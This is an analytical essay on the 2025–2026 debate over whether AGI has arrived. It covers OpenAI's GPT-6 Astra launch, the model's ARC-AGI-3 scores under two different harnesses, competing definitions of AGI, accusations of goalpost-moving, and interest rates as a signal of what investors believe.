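For most of the time it was in force, the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft rewarded OpenAI for saying that AGI had arrived, so it is a weak explanation for the company's caution about the term. The legal risk came partly from Musk's lawsuit, which claimed that OpenAI had already reached AGI and was therefore breaking an agreement to develop it for humanity. According to a copy on HackerNoon, the complaint quoted Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. After that, Musk could use any boast about AGI from OpenAI as evidence.

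OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval for its new structure in August 2025, and the two companies signed a preliminary agreement on September 11. It would have been tactful for Altman to play down AGI while Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration (see also Fortune, 2025), but there is no direct evidence that this was his reason. Goldman mentions a report that OpenAI's staff had argued about whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. So people inside the company were thinking about the contract when they chose what to publish. But the contract can't explain why Meta and Anthropic, which weren't parties to it, chose other words.

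The idea that companies avoided "AGI" because of its bad associations fits Anthropic best, since Amodei rejected the term in the same essay in which he complained about religious and science-fiction language. It fits the other companies poorly, because a company that wanted to sound less like science fiction would be unlikely to replace "AGI" with "superintelligence".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called AGI "purely a marketing term", and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes that description with approval. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues more broadly that people in AI benefit from using words with several meanings. They can impress investors with a word's grand meaning and defend it to critics with its modest one. The paper traces the habit to 1955, when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" partly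 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

Marketing is hard to test as an explanation because it can account both for companies using the word, to create hype, and for their dropping it, to manage expectations. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a claim that could be checked. He told Goldman that Altman's remark was a way to avoid regulation, and that companies find it smarter to talk about AGI "in private with their investors". If he is right, a company's private presentations should contain more about AGI than its public statements from the same months.

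Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public share sale is a partial test of Tegmark's suggestion that companies save their biggest ambitions for private meetings, because the company wrote it for investors but anyone can read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan, while playing down the dangers and trying to sound like a normal company. This supports the general idea that companies adjust their language to their audience, but not Tegmark's suggestion, since Anthropic stated a very large ambition in a public document.

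Marketing fits OpenAI's timing best of the four explanations. Altman was confident about AGI in January 2025 and cooled on the term around the time of a disappointing release. Brockman brought it back in September 2026 with the company's strongest model, when AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The term was still vague, and Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The technology columnist M.G. Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it as one. But the same sequence would also fit executives who lost some confidence in 2025 and regained it when their models improved. OpenAI's statements to its investors about AGI in August 2025 would help show which explanation is right.

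## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced AGI's arrival in an essay three years earlier. As Musser explains, they argued that language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar case in January 2026, arguing that earlier landmark systems each had one purpose, such as playing Go, while language models turned out to be useful for almost anything (quoted in Willison, 2026).

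### Claims before Astra

On a podcast in late 2025, Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested defining as a system that would do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. In February 2026 he told *Forbes* that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then explained that he had meant this in a spiritual sense, not a literal one.

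A comment in *Nature* that month argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with the flexibility to cope with the real world. Capraro also objected that the same answer can be reached in entirely different ways, according to New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026). That objection is weaker if AGI is defined by what a system can do, because how a model reached a correct answer then matters only as evidence of whether it will get the next unfamiliar question right.

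In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang an unusual test: whether AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He evidently didn't mean that AI could do most people's jobs or his own.

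### The launch and the response

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

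Brockman's claim was about a period more than a model, which makes it hard to refute. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement also left it unclear whether remarks like Brockman's would count, since he is an official representative who said he thought AGI was here but wouldn't declare it.

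Three days later Huang wrote online, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Nvidia and Crusoe both profit from such claims. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more chips would soon come online.

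On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory was good enough at monitoring its models, or at making them do what people intend, to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Someone could easily agree with both Huang and Pachocki, since the arrival of AGI would be a good reason for caution, although The Next Web presents them as having opposing views of the same model.

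Other researchers rejected the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her argument applies equally to the claim that Astra definitely isn't AGI.

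### Two scores on one test

Much of the dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because ARC Prize tested the model with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task.

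The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own methods of managing memory. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize tried both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

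| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory evidently made far more difference than extra reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the standard harness, even the highest setting reached only 62.7%, and it cost about 50% more to run ($26,098 compared with $17,332).

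The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The lower score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. For comparing Astra with people, the score with the adapter seems fairer. People remember what they were thinking between moves, and they would presumably also do worse if they had to start afresh from their notes each time. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

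To compare Astra with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This suggests that Astra did not win by brute force, which takes a huge number of moves.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calling the model the best the foundation had ever tested. But the foundation also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

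The results of ARC Prize's 2026 competition are another reason for caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3, an open-source system that runs offline, scored 72.56%. Presumably nobody would call that system AGI. The competition has its own conditions, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but a system built for the contest can apparently score well in these games without being able to do most other mental work.

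Other companies' models soon caught up with Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these scores for 2026:

| Month | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
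| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The jump from July to September looks larger than it was, because the provider adapter was new in September. With the standard harness, the best score still roughly doubled in six weeks, from about 30% to 62.7%. The choice of harness can also change which model is ahead. Mowshowitz gives scores with the standard harness of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, the reverse of their order in the table.

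It would be risky to conclude that Astra is AGI from its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and a model that has mastered ARC-AGI-3 might do just as badly on the next version. Treating 99.9% as proof of AGI would also mean that Google and Anthropic had it by mid-November.

### Astra compared with written standards

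A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which organizes research conferences on AGI, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, while noting that the field has never agreed on one. The tests range from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test", which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The evidence is indirect even for some of the tests that look easy for Astra. For Turing's test, it comes from earlier GPT models.

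The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. A company with one system that excels at mathematics and another that is good at office work doesn't yet have a general system. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* grades breadth and performance separately. It defines "emerging AGI" as a general system at least as good as an unskilled person, and it already put ChatGPT in that class. "Competent AGI" has to be as good as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. By this scale, emerging AGI already existed three years before Huang's announcement, and a claim of competent AGI needed much more evidence than he gave.

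In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Legg proposed a more detailed test. According to Kahn, it divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social understanding, and compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. AI would have to match the median adult in all ten.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also use ten areas, which they take from psychologists' research on human intelligence, and compare AI with a well-educated adult. Each area is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got nothing for long-term memory storage, so a model that was perfect in every other area but no better in this one would reach 90%. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and Astra followed 13 months later. At the same pace, Astra would score about

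57% + 13 × (57% − 27%) / 29 ≈ 70%

This is only a rough guess, since scores on many individual tests rose much faster than a straight line in 2026.

How far Astra falls short of these standards depends a good deal on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether an AI stores memories in its network or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him over the length of a game. But even Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". A new employee gets better at a job over months, and a test that lasts a few hours can't show whether an AI with a scratchpad would do the same.

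OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark for this sort of work. OpenAI did report 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages can't prove that Astra falls short, but they are lower than one would expect from a system that beats people at most work. The exact figures in OpenAI's launch post deserve some caution, because *Fortune* found that five of them changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

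### The AI effect

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, an accusation with a long history. In 2004 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop seeing the solution as a sign of intelligence, a tendency called the AI effect. A popular version, Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had only used brute force. Speech recognition and reading printed text also came to seem like ordinary engineering once they worked well.

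People can change their standard for reasons other than bias. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but Deep Blue played superbly and could do nothing else, which showed them that chess doesn't require it. When judging whether a skeptic is biased, it is useful to check whether they had already asked for more before the machine succeeded.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, had said in December 2024 that people would know AGI was here when nobody could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that rule, making a harder benchmark doesn't change the standard for AGI, provided ordinary people can still do it. If ARC Prize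 tried to make one and failed, that would favor calling the models AGI by its own standard. ARC Prize also openly reported a result that contradicted its expectation, before the launch, that AI would keep needing more actions than people.

In 2022, Marcus offered to concede his bet with Musk if AI could do any three of five things by 2029. These included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. For their December 2024 bet, Marcus and Brundage drew on two of Marcus's earlier essays and required AI to do eight of ten tasks. Three of the ten are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Because the other seven aren't enough to win, an AI has to do at least one of these three, which very few people ever manage. Forrester reasonably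 objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

Marcus's standard therefore rose between 2022 and 2024, but that was long before Astra, and Brundage agreed to the change. Marcus had also helped develop an easier standard, the 2025 definition based on a well-educated adult. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus called the declaration "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and referred to the ten tasks. He was at fault for choosing the harder of two existing standards, but less so than if he had invented a new one.

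He may also have applied it too strictly. On the day Astra launched, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to the discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. One task is to convert written proofs into checkable form, and within a week OpenAI announced that Astra had helped do this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet requires the same for arbitrary proofs, so this result alone wouldn't complete the task.

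Marcus's complaints about the technology have changed more than his tests. In December 2025 he said that language models lack knowledge of the world, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Nine months later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade, but he thought the key question was how robust this ability was. His co-author Capraro had already listed robustness as a requirement for general intelligence in February, so the demand was not new.

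Goertzel comes closest to showing the AI effect. In the book that popularized the term AGI, he required such a system to have reasonable self-understanding and self-control, to solve a variety of complex problems, and to learn to solve new ones. After using Astra, he told Musser that he could do everything it did, only more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark. His old definition doesn't mention creativity, and an AI doesn't have to surpass Goertzel to match people in general. But the definition does require learning, Astra's most doubtful ability, so he could have rejected the claim that Astra is AGI without adding a condition.

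### Whether supporters lowered their standards

According to Musser, AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep the two apart, while today's leading companies have been trying to erase it. One way to do that is to loosen the requirements for calling a system AGI.

OpenAI seems to have loosened its use of the term AGI. Altman said in late 2025 that the company had built AGI, without showing that any of its systems met the standard in its charter. He then defined superintelligence in a way close to what many people had meant by AGI. However, he had predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years and make surprisingly little difference to society, so his modest expectations predated the claim. By September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

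Brockman's standard also seems to have dropped within a few months. In Big Technology's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said text models were "going to go to AGI". According to a transcript on Versolexis, he described an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. If that was his idea of AGI, a model that scores 72.6% on a test of computer use hasn't reached it. If he considers Astra close enough, he should explain how many failures "almost any" allows.

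Huang's two announcements contradict each other, because AGI couldn't have arrived with Astra in September if AI had already achieved it in March. He accepted Fridman's narrow definition in March but gave no definition in September, so it is impossible to tell whether his standard rose or fell.

Capraro made the general version of this charge in February, saying that people who claim AGI has arrived had changed its meaning from robustness, generalization and reliability to doing well on benchmarks. The early definitions support him only partly. Neither Gubrud's nor Goertzel's includes benchmarks, robustness or reliability. But Gubrud required AI that organizations could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need human intelligence. They couldn't use a system that way if it often failed without warning, so his definition can fairly be read as requiring reliability, though critics have since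 made that requirement much more explicit.

Other supporters kept their original standards. Agüera y Arcas has based his claim on generality since 2023, so Astra's arrival changed nothing for him. Forrester applied criteria it had published in August 2025, but those were undemanding. Its first stage of AGI requires AI to work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out most of what "general" means. Forrester also says this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought possible, although its own forecast was for between 2026 and 2030.

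### Polls and interest rates

A poll could show whether Astra changed many people's minds, but the result would depend heavily on who answered and how the question defined AGI. Windows Central asked its readers whether the industry had already passed AGI, but such a poll reaches only people who chose to read about the subject. The LEAP panel would be a better group to ask, and the Forecasting Research Institute could ask the panelists whether AGI exists by the institute's written definition and then by their own. If far more of them said yes to one question than to the other, much of their disagreement would be about what the term means.

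Investors' behavior is another sign of what people believe. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the market didn't care about Huang's statement, and that economists would expect a real belief in AGI to show up in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is

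r = ρ + σg

where *g* is the expected growth rate of people's spending, *ρ* measures their impatience, and *σ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, then expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

If interest rates hardly move after such an announcement, investors probably don't expect explosive economic growth soon, though they might still think that AGI is here. The median LEAP expert predicted growth of only 5% in 2050 even after rapid AI progress. In this model, that growth would raise the interest rate to 6%, but not for more than twenty years.
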